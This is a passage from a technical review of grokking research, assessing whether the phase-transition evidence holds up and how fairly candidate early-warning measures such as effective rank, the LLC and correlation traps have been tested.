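The researchers then examined how the peak susceptibility grows with $p$. A power law, which grows without limit, would be consistent with a phase transition, and the curve $1 - e^{-bp}$, which levels off, with a smooth crossover. They compared the two using the Akaike information criterion (AIC), which penalises poor fit and extra parameters. Both models had two parameters, so the difference in AIC reflects only fit. The power law's AIC was lower by 11.4 in the first sweep and 16.8 in the second. By their formula, the levelling-off curve had about 2.4 times the power law's squared error over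 the 13 sizes in the first sweep and about 16 times over the six in the second. The power law also fit better for subtraction and multiplication, with crossings at 0.465 and 0.431.

The order of the transition remained unclear. In the first sweep, the minimum of the Binder cumulant $U$ extrapolated to 0.001 ± 0.157 for infinite $p$, which slightly favours a continuous transition. In the second, the two largest primes had negative minima and the extrapolated value was −0.67 ± 0.11, which may indicate a first-order transition. For example, if one run in five had a high $m$ and the others were near zero, then $U = 1 - 1/(3\times0.2) = -0.67$. But the runs should then fall into two groups, whereas the distributions had a single peak. A few extreme runs can also make $U$ negative, since it depends on fourth powers.

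### Weak points in the test

The modulus $p$ is a sensible measure of size because increasing it enlarges the task without changing its type, but the network's width stayed at 128. At $f = 0.4$, storing the training answers takes about 6,400 bits for $p = 53$ and about 540,000 for $p = 397$. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) found that the ratio of dataset complexity to model capacity alone predicts how long memorisation takes. At this fixed width, a larger $p$ therefore also makes memorising harder, which might sharpen the boundary. Bi and colleagues acknowledge that width could become the bottleneck at much larger $p$.

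The training limit was also 40,000 steps of 512 examples for every $p$. At $f = 0.4$, a network could go through its training data more than 13,000 times for $p = 53$ but only about 320 times for $p = 397$. Kataria found in *Compute-Optimal Scaling Laws for the Generalization Phase Transition in Grokking* that doubling the data fraction cuts the time to grok about fourfold. Some networks below the boundary may therefore have reached the limit before they could grok. Doubling the limit would show whether the boundary moves.

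The fluctuations here come from differences between random seeds, and nobody has shown that they follow the same rules as fluctuations in a magnet, which come from heat and for which theory gives the probability of each state. All 50 seeds in a condition also shared the same split of the table into training and held-out pairs. An unusually easy split would shift all 50 runs together, and the spread across seeds would not reveal it.

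The susceptibility is the variance of $m$ across seeds multiplied by the number of seeds, 50. For a magnet, the multiplier is the number of particles, which grows with the system. Because the multiplier here stays at 50, the growth that Bi and colleagues found comes only from the variance, which could increase just because the gap in $m$ between memorising and generalising networks widens with $p$.

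The researchers compared the power law with only one other model, $1 - e^{-bp}$, which can never rise faster than in proportion to $p$. The comparison could therefore also have favoured the power law if the peak grew slowly, then quickly, and levelled off beyond $p = 397$. The sizes span less than a factor of eight, and estimates of $1/\nu$ ranged from 0.5 to 3.0 depending on which sizes the researchers compared.

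The spread understates the uncertainty in the crossing. Bi and colleagues left out crossings away from the main cluster, and the shift from 0.390 to 0.418 between sweeps is larger than the second sweep's spread. The first sweep had no fractions between 0.40 and 0.50, which may explain the shift. If the boundary instead moves upward as $p$ grows, that would count against a transition, though neither sweep alone showed significant drift.

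The Binder cumulant $U$ also depends on where zero lies, so adding a constant to every $m$ would change it. Magnetization has a natural zero, but here $m = 0$ only means that five directions hold half the variance. A high $m$ also doesn't guarantee a useful solution. It would be high for a network whose activations had collapsed, like the network in the experiments by Truong and colleagues that never learned to add.

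The steeper rise of $m$ at larger $p$ is the most reliable result because it requires no fitting. It makes a phase transition plausible in this setting, but the other tests need to be repeated with wider networks, longer training and several data splits.

### Data fraction and training time

Bi and colleagues compared fully trained networks that had learned from different fractions of the data. Most complexity curves, including the rise and fall in compressed size that DeMoss and colleagues found, track one network during training. A sharp boundary between fully trained networks therefore does not show that any one network passes through a phase transition during training. The delay between memorisation and generalisation may also shrink as the task grows. In *Emergence via Phase Transitions* (2026), test accuracy when the network memorised the training data was about 0.38 for $p$ between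 23 and 41, but 0.76 for $p = 97$.

In *Scaling and Renormalization in Neural Networks*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) applied scaling to training time, treating the epoch as an inverse temperature and the sum of the squared weights as the order parameter. They recorded when each run reached 50% test accuracy and found that the relative spread of these times shrank with the modulus $p$ as $p^{-1/\nu}$, with $\nu \approx 1.40$ over seven moduli. A separate calculation that merged strongly coupled neurons into blocks gave 1.44.

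The shrinking spread shows that runs on larger tasks generalise at more similar times, but not that each run's jump becomes sharper, even though the agreement is striking. The spread may shrink because random differences average out over more training pairs. Fluctuations in the order parameter also peaked at epoch 118, well before the critical point, which Chen and colleagues placed at epoch 145 because accuracy rose fastest there. They caution that a collection of seeds is not a system in thermal equilibrium.

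Two other studies use network width as the size. In *Grokking as Dimensional Phase Transition in Neural Networks* (2026), an effective dimension calculated from bursts in the gradients rises gradually past 1 during grokking. In *Dimensional Criticality at Grokking Across MLPs and Transformers* (2026), a similar dimension falls below 1 on modular addition. The second study found a clear crossing only after aligning each run to its own moment of generalisation. Its control parameter is therefore time relative to that moment, which depends on the outcome, whereas an experimenter normally sets a control parameter in advance.

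### Rival accounts of grokking

Rubin, Seroussi and Ringel (2023), in *Grokking as a First Order Phase Transition in Two Layer Networks*, calculated what happens when two-layer networks train with added noise until their statistics settle. In one model, a "teacher" function generates the answers, and the order parameter $\Phi$ is the overlap between a neuron's weights and the teacher's. The probability of $\Phi$ is roughly proportional to $e^{-d\,S(\Phi)}$, where $d$ is the number of inputs, so when $d$ is large, nearly all neurons have values of $\Phi$ near the minimum of $S$. With more training data, a second minimum appears, at which neurons match the teacher. Once the two minima are equally low, some neurons move to the second while others stay at the first, like droplets forming in vapour.

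This is a first-order transition in the final state. Rubin and colleagues made the calculation tractable by using an approximation that removes the gap between training and test performance. Their calculation explains how useful features can appear abruptly, but not why they appear so long after memorisation.

Ersoy and Wiesner (2026), in *Noise-Driven Escape from Metastable Phases explains Grokking in Deep Neural Networks*, attribute the delay in grokking to *hysteresis*, in which a system stays in its old phase after another has become more favourable. They trained a linear network with 170 weights on a task with two features. From a random start, it learned both in about 10 epochs. When they started it in a state with only one feature, it stayed there for about 5,500 epochs before noise in the training steps carried it over a barrier. The logarithm of the escape time increased linearly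 with the ratio of batch size to learning rate ($R^2 = 0.991$). Trapping can therefore cause a long delay, but the researchers deliberately started this network in the trapped state, whereas networks in grokking experiments start from random weights.

Zhang, Shang and colleagues (2025), in *Is Grokking a Computational Glass Relaxation?*, reject the first-order account. For one-layer transformers and $p = 67$, they estimated how much of weight space has each combination of training loss and test accuracy. They found no bottleneck in volume between memorising and generalising weights at low training loss, and the most common test accuracy changed smoothly with the loss. They compare memorisation to cooling a liquid so fast that it becomes a glass, which then slowly settles into a more stable state.

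A two-axis map can miss barriers in other directions, and testing a single modulus cannot show how behaviour changes with size. Zhang and colleagues also kept the amount of data fixed, while Rubin and colleagues varied it, so the two results do not directly contradict each other. If the glassy account is right, longer training should move the boundary that Bi and colleagues found towards smaller data fractions.

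Gning and Dohmatob's model has a continuous transition in its end state. The final strength of the useful feature is

$$\theta_* = \max\left(0,\ 1 - \frac{\lambda}{\varepsilon q}\right),$$

where $\lambda$ is the weight decay, $\varepsilon$ the strength of the signal, and $q$ measures how much of the labels the irrelevant features cannot fit. As weight decay falls below $\varepsilon q$, the feature grows from zero without a jump. But the delay also occurs with no weight decay at all, far from this boundary. It arises because the network fits irrelevant features quickly and the useful one slowly.

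*Phase Transitions for Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (Montanari and Wang, 2026) comes closest to the physicists' definition, because it lets the number of examples and input dimensions both grow to infinity at a fixed ratio. For one neuron learning a squared function, Montanari and Wang derive a threshold of about 6 examples per dimension, and simulations with 1,000 to 4,000 dimensions match this threshold. Above it, the loss surface develops a downhill direction that points towards the right feature, so the neuron first overfits and later generalises. The delay before it generalises grows as the ratio falls towards 6. They prove that the downhill direction appears, but it is still a hypothesis that training then follows it.

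The Bayesian account compares the free energies of whole regions of weight space. In the earlier example of a simple and a complex solution, the probability of the complex one rises from 10% to 90% as the training set grows from about 3,180 to 3,280 examples. This switch resembles a first-order transition, and Rubin and colleagues' calculation is also Bayesian, so these accounts overlap. But the amount of data does not change while a network groks, and Lakkapragada found only a weak relation between free energy and the length of the delay.

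### What a two-sided activation score would have to pass

An order parameter must differ between the two phases. A two-sided score might not, because it can be equally low for a disordered network and for one with very simple activations. If it peaks between the two, it behaves more like a susceptibility. The peak of a score with a fixed maximum, such as the Jensen–Shannon score, cannot grow without limit, so researchers would have to test whether the peak narrows and settles at one value.

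To serve as an order parameter, a score would have to meet several conditions:

- It separates memorising from generalising networks on held-out inputs, and shuffling the activations removes the difference.
- Its value does not depend on the number of neurons, bins or samples alone. LMC complexity fails here, because its value for independent units changes with their number.
- It changes more sharply as the modulus grows, both at fixed width and when width grows with the task.
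- Its Binder curves cross at the same data fraction for different data splits and after longer training, and the crossing does not depend on an arbitrary choice of zero.
- Its fluctuations keep growing with size after allowing for any change in the scale of the score, and a power law fits them better than several kinds of levelling-off curve.
- It shows no such crossing for $x^3 + xy^2 + y$, the formula that networks memorised without generalising. A crossing there would mean that the score responds to memorisation or to the size of the table.

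## Testing whether a measure warns of a new capability

A measure can relate to a new capability in three ways. It can explain the change afterwards, as restricted and excluded loss do, because researchers can calculate them only after working out how the trained network functions. It can change along with test performance, as the LLC did with held-out loss during grokking. Or it can change before test performance does, which makes it a *precursor*. Only a precursor can serve as a warning, but many things change early in training, and most of those changes don't help predict what comes later.

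### Precedence without prediction

Suppose a researcher trains 100 networks. In 60 of them a new ability appears somewhere between step 5,000 and step 50,000, and in the other 40 it never does. A structure score dips at about step 500 in all 100 networks. The dip doesn't help predict which networks will gain the ability. It precedes the ability in all 60 networks that gain it, but it also occurs in the other 40, so a network that has shown the dip still has a 60% chance of gaining the ability, the same as without the score. The dip doesn't help predict timing either, because it comes at about step 500 whether the ability appears at step 5,000 or step 50,000.

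Compare an alarm that goes off in 48 of the 60 successful networks and in 4 of the 40 others.

| Signal | Successes with signal | Failures with signal | Chance of success after the signal | Chance of success without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dip at step 500 | 60 of 60 | 40 of 40 | 60% | No such networks |
| Alarm | 48 of 60 | 4 of 40 | 92% | 25% |

Unlike the dip, the alarm helps predict whether a network will succeed, although it misses a fifth of the successes. In a study of only the 60 successful networks, the dip would have looked like the better predictor.

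### A fair test

A fair test of a precursor has several parts:

- Researchers fix the alarm rule, including its threshold, before they see the runs on which they test it.
- Some of the networks never gain the ability, and the report gives the share of them that set off the alarm. These networks should be hard to tell from the successful ones, unlike those with extreme weight decay in the study of early synergy peaks.
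- The report gives the lead time, the number of steps between the alarm and the ability, and explains how the researchers dated the ability.
- Simple baselines get the same treatment. These include the loss, the log-probability of the correct answer, the total size of the weights (the *weight norm*) and the number of steps so far.

Howe (2026) ran a test of this kind on induction heads in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*. Howe trained 30 two-layer transformers, differing only in their random seed, on an artificial language with repeated passages. Another 15 networks could not form an induction head, because 10 were trained on text without repetition and 5 had only one layer. The alarm went off when a first-layer head began to attend to the previous token, a behavior that induction heads depend on.

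The ability appeared between steps 5,650 and 7,400. The alarm went off a median of 975 steps earlier, and never went off in the 15 blocked networks. Across the 30 networks, the order of the alarms almost exactly matched the order in which the ability appeared (a rank correlation of 0.977). A threshold on the training loss, chosen with hindsight, ranked the networks equally well but gave a median warning of only 50 steps. A signal that detects the change only while it is under way can therefore still have a high correlation.

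Howe then predicted that the ability would appear 825 to 1,125 steps after the alarm, and tested the prediction on new networks. It was right for 10 of 10 wider networks and for 9 of 10 that learned a different artificial language. But halving the learning rate more than doubled the gap between the alarm and the ability, so Howe instead predicted that the ability would appear at 1.11 to 1.36 times the alarm step. This was right in 5 of 5 runs at a new learning rate, but the predicted range is wide. For an alarm at step 5,500, it runs from step 6,105 to step 7,480, which is nearly as wide as the spread across all 30 original networks.

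Howe also designed a language in which attending to the previous token is useful for other reasons. In that language, the alarm went off in all 10 networks that could not form induction heads. Requiring a small improvement in copying at the same time removed these false alarms, and the median warning there was 1,900 steps.

The study's grokking experiments are less encouraging for general-purpose measures. Weight norm gave early warnings in ordinary runs, but its median lead fell to zero when Howe altered training so that weight size no longer correlated with generalisation. A spectral probe that needed no labels at first seemed to give 34,200 steps of warning, but it raised false alarms in a confirmation test and turned out to have detected mainly the changes to training. The alarm that worked relied on years of research into how induction heads function.

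### Signals before grokking

In *Distributional Spectral Diagnostics for Localizing Grokking Transitions*, Wang, Ying and Kanamori (2026) also counted false alarms. They tracked the log-probabilities of the correct answers to 100 training examples and fitted a linear rule for how their distribution changed over a short stretch of training. The alarm went off when the rule fitted ten times worse than usual for two stretches in a row.

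The alarm went off in 4 of the 5 networks that grokked and in 6 of the 12 that did not. So 40% of its alarms were correct, while 29% of all the networks grokked. The median lead was 1,068 steps, with a 95% interval of 142 to 2,426. A looser threshold caught all five grokking networks but also raised 11 false alarms. On another set of seeds, the original rule caught none of the grokking networks. Wang and colleagues also tried the method on hidden-layer activations, where it missed all four grokking runs. They attribute this to the method being built for one number per example.

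Weight norm almost perfectly separated grokking from non-grokking runs in a pool of 22, but when the researchers used it to predict when grokking would occur, it triggered no alarm in the grokking runs. The runs differed in weight decay, which directly affects the size of the weights, so the norm may mostly have reflected that setting.

Activations did better in *ILDR* (Golwala, 2026). The measure averages the activations on held-out inputs for each correct answer, then divides the distance between these averages by the spread around them. In eight networks that learned multiplication modulo 97, it rose to 2.5 times its baseline an average of 950 steps before held-out accuracy reached 95%. Weight norm crossed its own threshold about 450 steps after accuracy reached that level. But all eight networks grokked, so the false-alarm rate is unknown. The measure also uses the held-out answers, so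 held-out loss is the obvious baseline, but Golwala compared the measure only with weight norm and a gradient signal. Weight norm gave 12,600 steps of warning on permutations of five objects, so whether it gives advance warning depends on the task.

*Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry* (Xu, 2026) measures the slight difference in a network's weights when it trains on batch A and then batch B rather than B and then A. This difference rose before generalisation in all 15 grokking runs on a bracket-matching task, and in 11 of the 12 on a task that turns commands into actions. The paper also measures how closely the weights keep to a single direction as they change during training. This was a less reliable warning, because it changed before grokking on the bracket task but after grokking on the command task.

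Xu reports that at slow learning rates, the lead was 90–97% of the time to grokking. The signal therefore rose within the first tenth of that time, so it is more like the dip at step 500 than the long lead suggests. Nearly all the runs grokked, so they give little evidence about whether the signal also rises in networks that never grok.

### Jumps that come from the scoring rule

These lead times depend on when an ability counts as having appeared. In 2023, Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo argued that many sudden gains in language models come from the way researchers score them. They compared models of different sizes, but the argument applies equally to checkpoints. Suppose a task has five-digit answers and an answer counts only if every digit is right. If the chance of getting each digit right rises steadily from 50% to 70% to 90%, the score jumps from 3% to 17% to 59%,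 although nothing abrupt has happened in the model.

According to *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025), Schaeffer and colleagues argued that many of the jumps in capability became smooth curves under continuous scores, but accepted that some real discontinuities could exist. They disputed the claim that such gains are unpredictable, and *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) notes that they did not object to all-or-nothing scores as such.

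Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) replied in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* with experiments on more than 30 models. On four benchmarks of exam questions and mathematics problems, accuracy stayed at chance until the pretraining loss fell to about 2.2. On the two exam benchmarks, the probability of the correct choice also began to rise only around that point, so all-or-nothing scoring cannot fully explain the late improvement. A third score, based on squared error, began improving earlier, though Du and colleagues argue that this need not mean better performance.

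They also found that models with the same pretraining loss scored about the same regardless of size, when the training text and architecture were the same. A structure measure therefore has to improve on forecasts made from the loss alone. The order in which abilities appear is another baseline. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) found this order fairly consistent across models with 410 million to 13 billion parameters, so researchers could make a rough forecast from earlier models without measuring anything inside the new one.

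There is also causal evidence that some jumps are real. In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026), abilities appeared abruptly, at times that varied with the random starting weights. Copying learned attention patterns into an earlier checkpoint made the ability appear there too, which a scoring rule cannot do. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) likewise concludes that continuous scores smooth out some jumps but not others.

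*The Geometric Anatomy of Capability Acquisition in Transformers* (Billa, 2026) reproduced the scoring effect within single training runs. The log-probability of the correct answer reached the midpoint between its initial and final values 3 to 15 times earlier than accuracy reached 50%. Accuracy at that midpoint was typically 0–15%, so the models could not yet do the tasks. The midpoint is easy to reach because these models chose among 41 characters, and a model that started by guessing evenly and ended nearly certain would reach it when it gave each correct character a probability of about 16%.

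The output layer can also delay the date at which a capability appears in the model's behaviour. *Learning to Read Out* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2026) gave an early checkpoint of Pythia-1B the words "The keys to the cabinet". The checkpoint's own output layer gave "is" a higher probability than "are", but the final checkpoint's output layer, applied to the same activations, gave "are" the higher probability. In small models, raising only the output layer's learning rate closed this kind of gap sooner and hardly changed the final loss. A measure of hidden activations may therefore change before the behaviour does because the output layer takes longer to learn to use those activations.

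### Five measures on eight tasks

Billa made the broadest comparison of candidate precursors so far. Billa trained six transformers, with 405,000 to 151 million parameters, on eight tasks at three levels of difficulty, giving 144 combinations of model, task and difficulty. The tasks were copying, reversing, comparing, parity, sorting, addition, modular arithmetic and multiplication. An ability counted as acquired once accuracy stayed at 50% or more for three checkpoints in a row. At each checkpoint Billa computed the effective rank of the last layer's activations separately for each task, using 200 examples.

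Effective rank fell sharply within the first 200 to 1,000 steps, then recovered, and accuracy on the harder tasks improved only later. The low point for modular arithmetic was close to 2 at every model size, which is consistent with a solution that places numbers on a circle. Effective rank fell most in the layers near the output in all 32 cases Billa checked. For addition, modular arithmetic and multiplication, the low point came before the ability appeared in all 54 combinations of task, model size and random seed.

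In the smallest model, Billa compared effective rank with four other measures on these three tasks.

| Measure | What it describes | Moved before the ability | Time per checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effective rank | Spread of the activations | 8 of 8 | 1 second |
| Largest Hessian eigenvalue | Steepest curvature of the loss | 8 of 8, but noisy | 1 second |
| Gradient covariance rank | Variety of the gradients across batches | 8 of 8, but noisy | 6 seconds |
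| Gradient effective rank | Variety of the gradients across examples | 3 of 8 | 85 seconds |
| LLC | How fast the low-loss volume shrinks | No distinct event | 11 seconds |

Billa concludes that effective rank is the only reliable precursor of the measures tested, and only for tasks that are hard for the model. But its perfect record on those tasks is almost entirely due to how early effective rank collapsed. The collapse was over by about step 1,000 for every task, so it had to precede anything the network learned later. Hard tasks were learned later by definition, because Billa sorted the tasks into easy and hard by when the networks learned them. At the middle level of difficulty, no network learned a hard task before step 2,600. A warning issued at step 1,000 in every run would have had the same record. The learning rate was rising during those 1,000 steps, as it was in the warm-up phase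 that Li and colleagues observed, so the collapse may reflect the training schedule.

There were also almost no failures to test against. The networks learned 142 of the 144 combinations, and Billa stopped one of the two unsuccessful runs early. In the other, which was not stopped early, the smallest network failed to learn the hardest multiplication problems, but the comparison of measures excludes that case. Within the hard tasks, effective rank did not predict which ability would come first.

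Three Pythia models provided a test on ordinary text. Effective rank gave no early warning on seven easy benchmarks. On a harder task, logical deduction, Pythia-2.8B scored 0% up to step 10,000, 24% at step 50,000 and 50% at step 143,000. Its effective rank on the same prompts had reached its low point at step 32 and recovered by step 1,000. Billa reports a gap of about 49,000 steps, which appears to run from that recovery to the checkpoint at step 50,000. Pythia-410M's effective rank also collapsed and recovered, but its accuracy peaked at 28% and then dropped to 4%, which a fair test would count as a false alarm.

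How often effective rank comes first also depends on how the ability is scored. In the models with 7 million, 25 million and 85 million parameters, effective rank reached its low point before the model acquired the ability in 89–100% of hard cases when Billa used accuracy, but in only 22–33% when the ability counted as acquired at the midpoint of its log-probability. Billa prefers accuracy because a model at the midpoint can't do the task, which is a sound reason. But someone looking for a warning could watch the log-probability, which in most of these cases reached its midpoint before effective rank reached its low point.

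Billa also trained linear classifiers on the activations and found that they could identify correct characters before the model passed 50% accuracy. Part of this gap may again come from scoring, because the classifiers were scored on each character and the models only on whole answers. On addition, the smallest model's classifier got 75% of characters right. At that rate, three independent characters would all be right 42% of the time, which is close to the model's own accuracy of 43%.

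The comparison is weak evidence against the LLC. Billa estimated it only in the smallest model, with one set of sampler settings and a very strong pull towards the checkpoint. Repeated estimates agreed to within 5% but could still be inaccurate. According to the text, the LLC peaked at around step 400 and then declined. That peak also came before the model learned any of the hard tasks, so it is unclear why Billa counts the low point of effective rank as an event but not the LLC peak. One figure caption contradicts the text by describing the LLC as rising with accuracy.

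### When generalisation disappears again

Networks can also lose an ability. In *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking*, Prakash and Martin (2026) trained a small classifier on 1,000 images of handwritten digits for 10 million steps without weight decay. Test accuracy climbed after about 100,000 steps, peaked at about 1 million and then fell steeply, while training accuracy stayed perfect. A transformer that had learned modular addition also lost its ability to generalise after much longer training than usual. A warning system designed on the assumption that abilities are permanent once learned would miss these losses.

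The measure that detected the loss most clearly uses only the weights. It compares the eigenvalues of a weight matrix, after its entries are shuffled, with those that theory predicts for a random matrix. An eigenvalue far above the predicted range is called a *correlation trap*. The digit classifier had no traps before or during grokking, but after the collapse it had an average of 7.5 in the first layer and 1 in the second.

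Because the entries are shuffled, a trap can only indicate unusual values, such as a few extreme weights or a shifted average. It does not identify which computation the network has lost. Traps also appeared in a network with weight decay, where test accuracy fell only slightly, so their presence does not show how much ability the network has lost.

Prakash and Martin use a second signal, the exponent that describes how the largest eigenvalues of the unshuffled weights tail off. In the digit classifier it fell from 4.0 before grokking to 2.9 at peak accuracy and 1.1 after the collapse. In the addition network it rose, so the direction of change is not a reliable guide across networks. Four other measures did not clearly mark the loss of generalisation: weight norm, the share of inactive neurons, an entropy of the weights, and the change in output after removing a tenth of the weights. The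 share of inactive neurons, for example, kept rising through both the gain and the loss.

The paper reports that the exponent fell below the critical value of 2 just after test accuracy dropped, even though it describes the exponent as an early warning. The traps appeared at the onset of the collapse. Both signals are therefore better at detecting the loss than at forecasting it. Neither needs data, so someone with only the weights could still use them.

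### Identifying what a network has learned

A single number cannot show which ability is about to emerge, even if it reliably warns that one is coming. *Crosscoders* partly address this. They are sparse autoencoders that learn one shared list of features for several checkpoints, so researchers can follow the same feature through training. In *Crosscoding Through Time*, Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025) applied crosscoders to the middle layers of three language models with about 1 billion parameters each. For each feature, they estimated how much removing it would harm the model's ability to choose between singular and plural verbs, and how that effect was divided among the checkpoints.

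Pythia's accuracy on this task rose from near chance to over 90% between 128 million and 4 billion tokens of training. At 1 billion tokens, many of the important features responded to specific word fragments, such as the "-ans" in "vans". By 4 billion tokens there was a feature for plural nouns that denote people. The features kept changing after accuracy levelled off. A feature for prepositions had 99% of its effect at the last checkpoint, after 286 billion tokens, long after accuracy had stopped rising. The researchers could describe many of the changes in the features in words.

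The descriptions are partly subjective, and the estimated effects are approximate. Bayazit and colleagues also chose which checkpoints to study by looking for jumps in accuracy and activations, which makes the method a way to explain a change after it happens. Running it continuously during training would take a lot of computing time, since comparing three checkpoints took about 12 hours on one data-centre GPU.

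He and colleagues apply a crosscoder to the weights of the output layer at 32 checkpoints, so they don't need activations. In Pythia, this layer reorganised between 0.4% and 1.1% of the way through training, and broad categories of words, such as animals, became recognisable in its weights. This method identifies what changed more precisely than a drop in effective rank over the same early period does, but it covers only the output layer.

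### The measures compared

| Measure | Object measured | Treatment of noise | Cost | Best evidence of lead time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LMC, Jensen–Shannon and apparent complexity | Histogram or smoothed picture of activations | Low score for uniform or smoothed-out noise | Seconds | None; untested on activations across checkpoints |
| Epiplexity from the loss curve | Training data, through the loss | Left in the final loss | A training log | None beyond the loss itself |
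| O-information | Groups of neurons | Independent neurons score zero | Grows quickly with the number of groups | Early peak before grokking, with poor negative cases |
| Effective rank | Activations | Evenly spread noise scores highest | About 1 second in a tiny model | Before hard tasks, but also in a model that never learned one |
| Class separation | Activations and held-out answers | Spread within a class lowers the score | Low | About 950 steps in eight runs, none of which failed |
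| Lossy compressed size | Weights | Removed if the loss barely changes | A search at every checkpoint | None; size falls as test accuracy rises |
| LLC | Weights, through the loss | Ignored if it does not affect the loss | 11 seconds in a tiny model; about 200 GPU hours for one 3-million-parameter run | Peak before grokking, but held-out loss moved with it |
| Correlation traps | Weights | Compared with a random matrix | Low; no data needed | None; they appear as generalisation fails |
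| Log-probability residual | Answers to training examples | Compared with each run's own baseline | Low | 1,068 steps, with false alarms in half the failures |
| Previous-token score | One known type of attention head | Fixed threshold | Low, once researchers know the circuit | 975 steps, with no false alarms outside the trap language |
| Crosscoders | Activations or output weights | Left out of the sparse features | 6–12 GPU hours per comparison of activations | None; used after the fact |
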